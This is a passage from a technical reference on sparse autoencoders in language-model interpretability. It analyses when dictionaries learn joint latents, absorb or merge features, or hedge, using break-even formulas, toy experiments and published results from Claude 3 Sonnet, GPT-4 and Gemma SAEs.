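| Loss falls as | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Features with at least one latent grow as | $N$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

In the right-hand column, $\gamma$ is above 1, so the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the slots no matter how wide the dictionary gets, and the share that goes to newly found features tends to zero.

A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most frequent feature was a manifold and the others were on or off. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents tiled the manifold. (By this reference's arithmetic, a $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.1 gives about 3 million features.)

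Tiling makes joint latents harder to justify, because the features it leaves without a latent are more frequent. In this simulation, the best missing feature ranks about 3 millionth instead of 100 millionth, which makes it roughly 190 times as frequent.

Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. Language-model scaling laws might imply an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, and the firing rates of latents suggest higher values. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05. A similar $\beta$ in real dictionaries would put them in the bad regime.

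But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the origin, so the feature always has the same strength. When that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Two latents, one for each sign, can represent any value along a dimension. Since real features probably vary in strength, this is the paper's best argument against large-scale tiling.

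They also looked for the nearly parallel decoder columns that tiling would produce. The Gemma Scope SAEs had few. Some contained 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, none of those neighbours fired across 250 million tokens. SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1 had more close pairs, though these may be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

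The number of active latents matters too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 512 latents on synthetic mixtures of known manifolds. Groups of latents represented the manifolds' subspaces best when about four latents were active, and worse with fewer or more. When the number was set high, many redundant latents fired on each point.

### Twenty features and five latents

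A toy experiment tests the formula for a missing feature when more frequent features are weaker. It uses 20 independent, orthogonal features and an SAE with five latents. From feature 0 to feature 19, the probability rises linearly to 0.3 while the strength falls linearly from 20 to 1. Because the penalty is so small, the formula predicts that the SAE will learn the features with the largest $p\,m^2$. The values below assume that the probability rises in steps of 0.015.

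| Feature | Probability | Strength | $p\,m^2$ | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 17 | 17.3 | no |
| 4 | 0.075 | 16 | 19.2 | yes |
| 6 | 0.105 | 14 | 20.6 | yes |
| 8 | 0.135 | 12 | 19.4 | yes |
| 9 | 0.150 | 11 | 18.2 | no |
| 19 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.3 | no |

The SAE learned exactly features 4 to 8, with both tied and untied weights. It left out 11 features more frequent than any it learned, so an SAE learns the most frequent features first only when strengths are equal. The prediction was fairly precise, since feature 4 is ahead of feature 9 by only about 6%.

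The experiment doesn't test joint latents in the same way. The L1 coefficient was below 0.01, so a joint latent for two of the learned features would have saved less than 0.1, while a latent for feature 9 would have saved about 18.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can count how often a concept's name appears in text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The concepts all had unambiguous one-word names and together covered a wide range of frequencies.

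For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude explained each latent based on the text that activated it, and a human rater judged whether the explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching a proxy for the SAEs' training data for its name with a space on either side, which produces some false matches for words such as "lead".

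| Latents in the SAE | Share dead after training | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. They infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

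This matches the allocation model's prediction for the order in which features are learned, but not for the rate. Live latents increased about 12-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, and the threshold fell by about the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and one slot per feature, the threshold should have fallen about 40-fold. This may be because frequencies fall more slowly with rank, with $\alpha$ close to zero. That would also make large-scale tiling unlikely, since $\alpha$ would probably be below $\beta$.

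The other possibility is that many of the added slots went to something other than new features. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a 12-fold fall in the threshold means that only about five times as many features were found. San Francisco is an example of where the other slots might have gone, since the smallest of the same SAEs had one latent for it, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Some of those eleven could be joint latents, but the frequency data can't distinguish them from new, more specific features.

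A concept may also be a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dictionary with both might lose much less than 1 each time the city came up, so a dedicated latent for the city would be worth less than $p_C(1-\lambda)$. The dedicated latent could itself be a joint latent for those two features, and the test would still count it as a success.

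The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's own, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE seldom saw it or because the model represents it weakly. A shortage of slots also can't be the whole explanation. The largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model can list them all, and some 22 million of the SAE's latents were dead. An optimal dictionary would have used those slots, but in practice a joint latent may take a slot that training would otherwise have left empty, in which case it displaces no other latent.

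### Later evidence on frequency

Nobody appears to have repeated the concept test on another model. In the closest later work, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every wider SAE, and those that fired more often were more likely to have one. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a random latent with matches in every wider SAE fired more often than a random latent without them in 80% to 92% of comparisons. The relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs. *Position* (2025), which argues for judging SAEs by whether they learn the same features in every run, also reports a stronger link between frequency and reproducible learning in larger dictionaries.

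These frequencies are the latents' own firing rates, though, so the results don't show that each latent represents a single feature. A joint latent for a common pair could also persist from one width to the next.

The theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't exclude joint latents by assumption, but it guarantees much less than the allocation model does. It guarantees that a feature is recovered only if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of *all* features ranked below $N$. For the power law with $\alpha = 0.5$, this covers on the order of $N^{1/3}$ features, or about 50 for 131,072 latents, ignoring the unknown constant. Their simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share.

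The most demanding check uses synthetic data in which every feature is known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features with unequal frequencies, correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The measurements fit this assumption only loosely. Supervised classifiers detected those features with an average F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the latents of the best SAE design averaged about 0.88 on the features they matched best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with fewer latents than features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features. When they strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the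 activations better but detected individual features slightly worse.

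## The break-even frequency

Under L0, a joint latent for A and B saves $\lambda\,p_{AB}$ per token, and a latent for the best missing feature C gains $p_C(1-\lambda)$. The two are equal when

$$p_{AB}^* = p_C\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is the break-even frequency. If A and B co-occur more often than this, using the slot for a joint latent lowers the loss more than using it for C. Below that frequency, the slot should go to C. The formula was calculated for this reference and applies to the base case.

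In the running example, "the" in mathematical prose occurs on 15 of every 10,000 tokens. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a joint latent for it is the better choice only if the best missing feature occurs on fewer than 1.7 of every 10,000 tokens.

Under L1, both sides need the correction for shrinkage, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{AB}^*}{p_C} = \frac{(1-\lambda/2)^2}{(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \lambda^2/4}.$$

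For a missing feature that occurs on one token in a thousand ($p_C = 0.001$), the break-even frequencies are:

| $\lambda$ | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0024 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair must be 9 times as frequent as the missing feature, C, under L0 and about 16 times as frequent under L1. This threshold falls quickly as $\lambda$ rises, because a larger $\lambda$ increases the saving from the joint latent and reduces the gain from C. The pair can be rarer than C once $\lambda$ is above 0.5 under L0, or above 0.87 under L1.

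A pair can't be more common than its rarer member. So at $\lambda = 0.1$, the joint latent can be justified only if A and B are each at least 9 times as common as C. Till assumed that A and B are far more common than C, and his argument depends on that assumption when $\lambda$ is small.

We can also solve for the price. The joint latent displaces C when

$$\lambda > \frac{p_C}{p_C + p_{AB}}.$$

Till doubted that a good intermediate $\lambda$ must exist. In the base case one always does, because any positive $\lambda$ below this value keeps C. If C occurs on 20 tokens in 10,000 and the pair on 15, the limit is a comfortable 0.57. But if C occurs on only one token in 10,000, the limit is 0.06. A real dictionary uses one $\lambda$ for all its features, and a $\lambda$ low enough to keep the rarest ones may be too low to keep the code sparse, so his doubt is reasonable for rare features.

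### Other cases

The complications from the previous two sections change one side of the equation or the other.

| Change to the base case | Break-even under L0 | Multiple of $p_C$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $p_C(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ | 9 |
| Joint latent for three features | $p_C(1-\lambda)/(2\lambda)$ | 4.5 |
| Pair has an extra component, $\delta^2 = 0.05$ | $p_C(1-\lambda)/(\lambda+\delta^2)$ | 6 |
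| Strengths of A and B vary, $\sigma = 0.1$ | $p_C(1-\lambda)/(\lambda-\sigma^2)$ | 10 |
| C has strength $m = 0.5$ | $p_C(m^2-\lambda)/\lambda$ | 1.5 |

The last row matters most. If the missing features are weak as well as rare, joint latents become competitive much sooner.

For TopK, let $r$ again be the average reduction in error on tokens with both A and B, and let $q$ be the share of C's tokens that still have a free place. The break-even is then $p_C\,q/r$. If tokens with C are as crowded as tokens with A and B, $q$ is $1-r$, which gives

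$$p_{AB}^* = p_C\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.4$, the pair only needs to be 1.5 times as common as C. If every token has spare places, $r$ is zero and no pair in the base case is common enough. For BatchTopK, the square of the cut-off activation replaces $r$.

If joint latents reduce error at a fixed number of active latents, then breaking them up should increase it. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE with a penalty on latents that decompose into others. Its latents were more atomic, but its squared error was 9.3% higher than that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with the same average of 64 active latents. This fits a positive $r$, but an extra training constraint usually worsens reconstruction anyway, so the loss of joint latents may not explain the whole increase.

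### The rule without a list of features

For a language model, nobody knows which feature C is or how often it occurs. Fortunately the rule doesn't require it. Let $L$ be the lowest total loss per token (error plus penalty) that $N$ latents can achieve. One more slot, in its best use, is worth $-\partial L/\partial N$, and a joint latent breaks even when

$$\lambda\, p_{AB}^* = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial N}.$$

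In the base case the right-hand side is $p_C(1-\lambda)$. The rule also applies when the best use of a slot is something else, such as one more latent on a manifold.

Both sides can be estimated from a sweep, in which researchers train SAEs at many widths $N$ and many numbers of active latents $k$ and record the error $E$. The slope of $E$ in $N$, at fixed $k$, is the value of a slot. The slope in $k$ gives the price, because an SAE with an L0 penalty does best where one more active latent per token lowers the error by exactly $\lambda$. Dividing one by the other,

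$$p_{AB}^* = \frac{\partial E/\partial N}{\partial E/\partial k}.$$

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* supplies the numbers. Its fit for TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-4, rearranged, is

$$E = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,N^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The second term is error that no increase in width removes. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the layer. Taking the two slopes gives:

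| $N$ | $k$ | Value of a slot | Price of an active latent | Break-even joint frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0021 | 1 in 7,900 tokens |
| 131,072 | 128 | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0004 | 1 in 1,500 tokens |
| 16.8 million | 32 | $9.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0019 | 1 in 2.0 million tokens |

These are low thresholds. The invented pair in the running example, at 1 token in 667, is above all three. In the first row, the average latent fires on 1 token in 4,096, so a pair breaks even when it co-occurs about half as often as an average latent fires. (This is compatible with a ratio of 9 in the base case, because the best missing feature is much rarer than the average feature in the dictionary.)

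Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 raises the break-even frequency about fivefold, because the value of one more active latent falls about fivefold while the value of a dictionary slot hardly changes. Increasing the dictionary's width 128-fold lowers the break-even frequency about 250-fold.

The fit also gives a rough idea of a realistic $\lambda$. In the first row, 32 active latents explain 58% of the variance, or 1.8% each if they are orthogonal and equally strong. The penalty of 0.0021 is 12% of that, so $\lambda \approx 0.12$ in the base case. The other two rows give 0.08 and 0.09, so the value of 0.1 in the examples is about right for these SAEs.

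These thresholds are rough because the slope in $k$ is an average over all tokens. A freed place probably helps more on a token with both A and B, since such tokens tend to have more active features. That would lower the thresholds.

### What can go wrong with the estimate

The $\lambda$ in the formulas is relative to a feature's squared length, but published coefficients usually aren't. For features of strength $m$, converting a published coefficient to $\lambda$ means dividing it by $m^2$ under L0 and by $m$ under L1. Doubling every activation therefore divides the effective $\lambda$ by four under L0 and by two under L1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* rescales every activation to length one. If 32 equally strong, orthogonal features share that length, each has a squared length of 1/32, so an L0 coefficient of 0.003 corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.1$.

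The ratio of two slopes avoids this problem only if both slopes come from the same sweep, because different sweeps can normalize the error differently. The GPT-4 sweep divides the error by the error from always predicting the mean activation, while *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's error by the squared length of its activation.

Zaher and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. With $k = 50$ and no error floor in the fit, the error fell as $N^{-0.23}$ at one layer of the 2B model and as $N^{-0.12}$ at another. At equal error and width, an extra latent therefore reduces the error about half as much at the latter layer. The GPT-4 thresholds don't carry over to other layers or models.

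The rule applies to the best possible dictionary, while a sweep measures trained ones. Zaher and colleagues point out that the wider Gemma Scope SAEs had too little extra training for their width, and that the widest are furthest from convergence. Undertraining the wider SAEs makes a slot look less valuable than it is, so the estimated threshold is too low. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the SAE with 128,000 latents even had a higher error than the one with 16,000, which would imply a negative break-even frequency.

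The estimate is circular because a measured slope in $N$ already includes the effect of joint latents. If training used every added slot for a joint latent, the slope would equal the saving from the last one, and the formula would return that pair's joint frequency. The estimate is still a valid threshold, but we can't use it to infer how common the missing features are, or whether added slots mostly go to features or to pairs.

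Firing rates give another estimate of $p_C$, with the same weakness. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing rate and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. Their model has $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes imply a negative $\alpha$, between about −0.4 and −0.3, rather than the value of about 0.5 to 0.7 that they infer. If the slopes also described the missing features, doubling the width would lower the threshold by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7, compared with about 2.2 from the GPT-4 fit.

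### First prediction: spare slots go to pairs

When no feature is missing, $p_C$ is zero and so is the break-even frequency. The dictionary then gains from giving a joint latent to any pair that ever co-occurs. Extra latents can lower the loss even without careful placement. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two.

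The toy experiment with eight untied latents and four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs, tests this directly. It used an L1 penalty. Four latents are enough to represent everything, which leaves four spare. After training:

- one spare latent had become the joint latent mentioned earlier, for features 0 and 1;
- one duplicated another latent;
- two were dead.

The optimum would have used all four spare slots. Each of the six pairs co-occurs on 4% of inputs, so under L0 the first joint latent saves $0.04\lambda$ out of a total penalty of $0.8\lambda$. A second one, for features 2 and 3, would save another $0.04\lambda$, and the ReLU weights from the comment thread on Till's post can handle both pairs at once. With an ideal encoder, the best use of the four slots is four pairs, which together save $0.13\lambda$ rather than $0.16\lambda$ because overlapping pairs sometimes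 compete for the same feature. A joint latent for three features would add less, since any three co-occur on only 0.8% of inputs.

Under an L1 penalty, every saving is smaller, but a joint latent still gives a saving for four pairs. The SAE achieved about 30% of the available saving under either penalty. As predicted, a joint latent can appear for independent features, but the predicted number of joint latents was wrong, at least in this one run.

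A dead latent stays dead because it outputs zero on every input, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss and gradient descent doesn't update them. Duplicates persist because splitting an activation between two identical latents incurs the same L1 penalty as using one.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in its 16-million-latent SAE trained with them. One countermeasure is to train dead latents to reproduce the remaining reconstruction error. It might not have helped in this experiment, because a joint latent here lowers the penalty, not the error.

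### Second prediction: a higher price means more joint latents

Raising $\lambda$, or lowering the number of active latents, should lower the threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* varies the number of active latents, and its results at first seem to match this prediction.

Its smallest experiment has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features correctly. In a second SAE, with an average of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each also output some of feature 0. The second SAE started from the correct features, so training must have moved it away from them.

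A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations, about 11 of them present at a time. The SAE learned every feature when it had 11 active latents. With only 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were affected most. The mixtures had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Raising the number of active latents to 11 during training didn't fully correct an SAE that had started with too few, but lowering it to 11 did correct one that had started with too many.

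However, joint latents can't explain the small experiment, for three reasons.

1. There was no slot for one. The SAE had five latents for five features, so a joint latent would have had to displace a feature present on 40% of inputs.
2. When the paper made feature 0 *negatively* correlated with the others, their latents wrote a negative amount of it. A joint latent writes the sum of its features, never a difference.
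3. Mixing didn't follow joint frequency. Features 1 and 2 co-occur on 16% of inputs and their latents never mixed. In the negative version, features 0 and 1 co-occur less often than that, and feature 1's latent still included some of feature 0.

The paper attributes the mixing to *feature hedging*, in which an SAE that can't represent a feature properly makes up for it through correlated latents. A simple calculation shows why this fits. Suppose feature 0 never gets a place of its own, and the decoder's bias writes its average amount, $p_0$, on every input. When feature 1 is present, feature 0 is present with probability $q_1$. The best amount of feature 0 for feature 1's latent to add is then

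$$q_1 - p_0,$$

which lowers the average squared error on those inputs by $(q_1-p_0)^2$. The amount is positive for a positive correlation, negative for a negative one, and zero for independent features, as in the experiments. (In the real SAE, feature 0 loses its place only some of the time, so the amounts would be smaller.)

Hedging depends on the correlation between features, while the saving from a joint latent depends on how often the features occur together, so an experiment could separate the two effects. It would use independent features and a dictionary with a few spare latents, but allow too few latents to be active at once. Joint latents should appear under these conditions without hedging.

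The paper's JumpReLU results are easier to reconcile with the break-even formula. The number of active latents stayed close to the correct 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. In the base case, the best dictionary changes only when $\lambda$ crosses a break-even value. The rarest of the 50 features is present on 5% of inputs, and the two most common would co-occur on about 12% if they were independent. The best dictionary should therefore stay the same until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.3, when the first joint latent displaces a feature.

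The true features of Gemma-2-2b are unknown, so the paper measures mixing indirectly. It projects activations onto all the decoder directions, ranks the projections, and takes one from about halfway down. If each latent represents a single feature, most latents should barely overlap with a given activation, so this projection should be small.

For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the value rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. At layer 12, the value for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at 200 to 250 active latents. On a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, performance using only a few latents per task peaked in about the same range. Most public SAEs in the paper's survey have fewer than 100 active latents.

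This is good evidence that too few active latents make dictionaries worse, but not evidence for joint latents in particular. The measurement would rise with either a latent that writes A + B or a latent for B that includes a little of A through hedging, because both overlap with activations that contain only A.

Absorption also changes in the predicted direction. Shi and colleagues cite a sweep in which average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with both width and sparsity, which both lower the break-even frequency. But in absorption the joint latent can take over the slot of the more specific feature, so the saving doesn't have to exceed the loss from giving up another latent.

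## Joint latents that need no extra slot, or free one

The break-even frequency is based on the assumption that a joint latent takes its own slot. But a dictionary can also get a joint latent by changing existing latents. It can *absorb* A into the latent for B, which leaves the number of latents unchanged, or *merge* the latents for A and B, which frees a slot.

| Move | Latents before | Latents after | Slots |
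|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | A, B | A, B, A + B | one more |
| Absorbing | A, B | A, A + B | no change |
| Merging | A, B | A + B | one fewer |

Absorbing and merging have separate thresholds. The thresholds below are this reference's own calculations for the base case unless a source is cited.

### When absorbing lowers the loss

After absorption, B's latent decodes to A + B, and A's latent doesn't fire when both features are present. Each co-occurrence then incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. But the dictionary no longer has a latent for B by itself. When B occurs alone, the best reconstruction is half of A + B. This misses half of B and adds half of A, which is absent, so the squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

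Under L0, with $\lambda$ below ½, absorption therefore lowers the loss when

$$\lambda\, p_{AB} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_B - p_{AB}).$$

In other words, the odds of A given B must exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, or

$$P(A \mid B) > \frac{1}{1+2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$, A must be present on more than 83% of the tokens with B. (Tilting the new latent slightly back towards B lowers this to 82.6%.)

This condition doesn't depend on the best missing feature, because the joint latent needs no extra slot. The joint frequency matters only relative to the frequency of B, so even a very rare pair can meet the condition. The pair of "the" and mathematical prose doesn't meet it, because only 7.5% of the tokens in mathematical prose are "the", and only 3% of "the" tokens are in mathematical prose. Neither latent should therefore absorb the other feature, and a joint latent for this pair needs its own slot.

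If B never occurs without A, absorption needs no extra latent and lowers the loss at any positive $\lambda$. Chanin and colleagues gave their proof for this case.

Under L1, absorption is a matter of degree. Suppose B's latent writes a small share $s$ of A, and A's latent fires that much less on co-occurrences. This saves about $\lambda s$ on each co-occurrence and adds an error of about $s^2$ on each token with B alone. For small $s$ the saving is always larger, so some absorption seems to pay for any pair that co-occurs. However, the decoder bias can also write a little of A on every token. Once the bias has adjusted, the best small share is

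$$s \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\bigl[\text{odds}(A \mid B) - \text{odds}(A \mid \text{not } B)\bigr],$$

which is zero for independent features. Complete absorption is the best choice only when the odds of A given B are above roughly $1.7/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this corresponds to a probability of about 94%.

### Toy experiments with 100% and 95% co-occurrence

In the toy experiment described earlier, with four features and four latents, the SAE absorbed completely at a very low penalty, which agrees with the case of perfect co-occurrence. When the features were independent, the same SAE learned all four correctly. Absorption also appeared when the researchers represented ten features in nine dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

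In another pair of runs, feature 1 occurred with feature 0 only 95% of the time. The table shows how strongly the latents fired at two L1 coefficients.

| Features present | Coefficient 0.005: latent for 0 | Coefficient 0.005: latent for 1 | Coefficient 0.02: latent for 0 | Coefficient 0.02: latent for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
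| 1 only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At 0.005, the latent for feature 1 supplied about 39% of feature 0. At 0.02, absorption was complete.

To compare these results with the formulas, we need to know whether the training code summed the squared error over the 50 dimensions or averaged it, because averaging would make $\lambda$ 50 times the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.02, shrinkage should reduce the activation for feature 0 alone to 0.99 if the code summed the error, and to 0.50 if it averaged. The SAE's activation was 0.98, so the code evidently summed the error, and $\lambda$ is close to the coefficient.

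The formulas then predict far less absorption than the SAE showed, though they correctly predict that absorption increases with the penalty. At 95% co-occurrence, the best share is about 5% for $\lambda = 0.005$ and 17% for $\lambda = 0.02$. Complete absorption would be best only above $\lambda \approx 0.08$. Both runs would fit the formulas if feature 1 had been alone in about 0.5% of its occurrences instead of 5%. If it wasn't, training must have stopped some distance from the optimum.

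At the higher coefficient, the *encoder* of feature 1's latent also responded to feature 0, which the researchers couldn't explain. A likely reason is that the latent needs two different activations. Its decoder direction is $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$, so its best activation is 1.41 when both features are present and 0.71 when feature 1 is alone, very close to the 1.40 and 0.70 in the table. The encoder can produce that difference only by giving feature 0 a positive weight, and it then needs a negative bias to keep the latent inactive when feature 0 is alone. With perfect co-occurrence, feature 1 is never alone, so the encoder doesn't need the extra weight.

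The researchers inferred from the first of these experiments that absorption will happen whenever features co-occur. That inference is too strong, because the SAE easily separated independent features, which also co-occur. *A is for Absorption* makes the narrower claim that hierarchies cause absorption.

### "Starts with S" and "short"

Hierarchies are easy to find in language. The word "short" starts with S, so $P(A \mid B) = 1$ when $A$ is the feature "starts with S" and $B$ is the feature "short".

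Chanin and colleagues found absorption for this pair in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and classifies them fairly well (F1 score of 0.81). It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, does.

They then checked whether latent 1085 also carries first-letter information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

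In a spelling task, switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. Removing the probe's direction from latent 1085 beforehand eliminated this effect, so the model was using the absorbed part of the latent to spell the word.

They saw absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Their absorption rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it counts a token only if none of the main latents activates and one other latent has a dominant effect.

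Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs. The threshold for absorption doesn't depend on width, but the specific feature must already have a latent. A narrow dictionary may have a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", so there is no "short" latent to absorb the first-letter feature. A wider dictionary has latents for many more words, so absorption is possible in more cases.

Sparser SAEs also absorbed more. In the base case, $\lambda$ shouldn't matter for a perfect hierarchy, because absorption reduces the loss for any positive $\lambda$. But real features vary in strength, and a joint latent can't follow their changing proportions, which causes reconstruction error. When $\lambda$ is higher, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by more, which can offset more of this error.

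### When merging lowers the loss

Merging replaces the latents for A and B with a single latent for A + B, which also has to serve when either feature occurs alone. Each lone occurrence adds an error of ½, and each co-occurrence saves $\lambda$. The free slot can go to the best missing feature, C, which gains $(1-\lambda)p_C$. For $\lambda$ below ½, merging lowers the loss when

$$\lambda\, p_{AB} + (1-\lambda)\,p_C > \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_{\text{one}},$$

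where $p_{\text{one}}$ is the share of tokens with exactly one of A and B.

A common missing feature makes merging more attractive and adding a joint latent less attractive. Suppose A and B are each present on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and both are present on 80. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the total reductions in loss are as follows, with negative numbers for increases.

| Move | C on 5 tokens | C on 20 tokens |
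|---|---|---|
| Using a new slot for a joint latent instead of C | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 | 8 − 18 = −10 |
| Absorbing A into B's latent | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Merging A and B to make room for C | 8 + 4.5 − 20 = −7.5 | 8 + 18 − 20 = 6 |

The SAE should give the pair its own slot when C is rare. When C is more common, the SAE should keep only the joint latent and use the other slot for C. If C occurs on 9 to 13 tokens, no joint latent is worthwhile.

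Merging isn't the only way to make room for C. The SAE could simply drop B, the rarer of the two features, at a cost of $(1-\lambda)p_B$. Merging is the better option only if

$$p_{AB} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{A\text{ alone}} - \bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda\bigr)\,p_{B\text{ alone}}.$$

The pair in the table easily passes this test. "The" in mathematical prose fails it, because the pair occurs on only 15 tokens and the right-hand side is 168.5. If a feature without a latent were common enough to displace an existing one, the SAE should drop the latent for mathematical prose and leave the latent for "the" as it is.

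A toy experiment produced a merger like this. It used the 20 features and five latents described earlier, where the SAE had learned features 4 to 8. The researchers then made feature 6 present whenever feature 5 or feature 7 was. A tied SAE trained on the new data represented features 5, 6 and 7 with two latents, both mixtures, and used the freed latent for feature 3.

The arithmetic supports this outcome. Assume that feature 6 keeps its old probability on inputs without feature 5 or 7. One latent for 5 with 6 and another for 7 with 6 would then leave an average squared error of about 6, given ideal activations. A latent for feature 3 removes about 17. Dropping any of the three related features outright would add at least 20, so merging was the only profitable way to free a slot. (Feature 9 would have been worth about 5% more than feature 3, but the SAE didn't choose it.)

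A further experiment added a loss term that penalises a latent for overlapping with inputs on which it fires weakly. The mixtures disappeared, and each latent matched one feature. However, the SAE left out feature 6, even though it was the most valuable feature to represent. Preventing a merger doesn't give the SAE an extra slot, so it has to leave out something else.

### Hedging as partial merging

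A merged latent can contain more of A than of B. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study the case in which a latent mostly represents one feature and includes a little of another that has no latent of its own. This is the hedging discussed earlier in connection with too few active latents, but here it is caused by too few slots.

Their simplest experiments use two orthogonal features and an SAE with one latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. When feature 2 was independent of feature 1, the latent matched feature 1 exactly, and the decoder bias included feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, equal to feature 2's frequency.

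They then allowed feature 2 to appear only with feature 1, on a fifth of its occurrences. The latent now contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The best ratio $t$ is easy to calculate. It balances the error on inputs with feature 1 alone against the error on inputs with both, and satisfies

$$\frac{t}{1-t^2} = \frac{p_{\text{both}}}{p_{1\text{ alone}}}.$$

Substituting 5% and 20% into the right-hand side gives $t = 0.24$, which matches the experiment. As feature 1 occurs alone less and less often, $t$ approaches 1 and the latent becomes an ordinary joint latent.

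The formula doesn't contain $\lambda$, because one latent fires on each of these inputs whatever the latent's direction. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 penalty didn't move the minimum of the loss.

A stronger L1 penalty can even reduce the mixing. In another run, feature 2 was present on 20% of inputs with feature 1 and on 10% of those without it. The latent included some of feature 2 when the L1 coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.1. A latent that responds to feature 2 also fires when feature 2 is alone, and at the higher coefficient this adds more to the loss than it removes. Raising the coefficient should instead favor joint latents, so varying it is another way to tell them apart from hedging.

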